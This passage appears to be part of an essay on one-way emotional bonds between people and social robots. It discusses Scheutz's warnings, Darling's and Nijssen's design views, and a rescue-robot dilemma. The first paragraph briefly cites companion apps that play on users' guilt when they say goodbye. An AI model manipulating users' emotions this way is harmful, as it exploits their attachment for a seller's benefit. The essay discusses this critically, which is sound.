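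Matthias Scheutz, one of the researchers behind the paperweight experiment, worries more about the person. His 2012 chapter, *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, argues that people bond with robots that can't return the feeling, and that companies could use these bonds to influence them. The companion apps that play on people's guilt when they say goodbye are close to what he feared.

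People also form one-way bonds with fictional characters and dead relatives, and often value them. The danger seems to come from sellers who can exploit the bond, so a rule against manipulative messages would address it more precisely than general suspicion of attachment. Scheutz also considers having robots keep reminding people that the robots are machines without feelings. Many of the people who felt bad about hitting Pepper already knew that, so reminders may do little.

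In *Who's Johnny?*, Darling recommends encouraging people to see a robot as a companion when this helps the robot do its job, and discouraging this view when the robot needs to serve as a tool. Nijssen similarly thinks, according to Innovation Origins, that robots in factories and operating theatres should look functional, while their social side matters more in schools and nursing homes.

This fits the evidence better than a single rule for all robots, but it assumes that each robot has one role and that its maker controls how people see it. A rescue robot may need to comfort a trapped survivor while its crew stays prepared to sacrifice it. Its designers could give it a warm voice that only the survivor hears and send the crew plain text, but the crew would still know about the voice and might name the robot.
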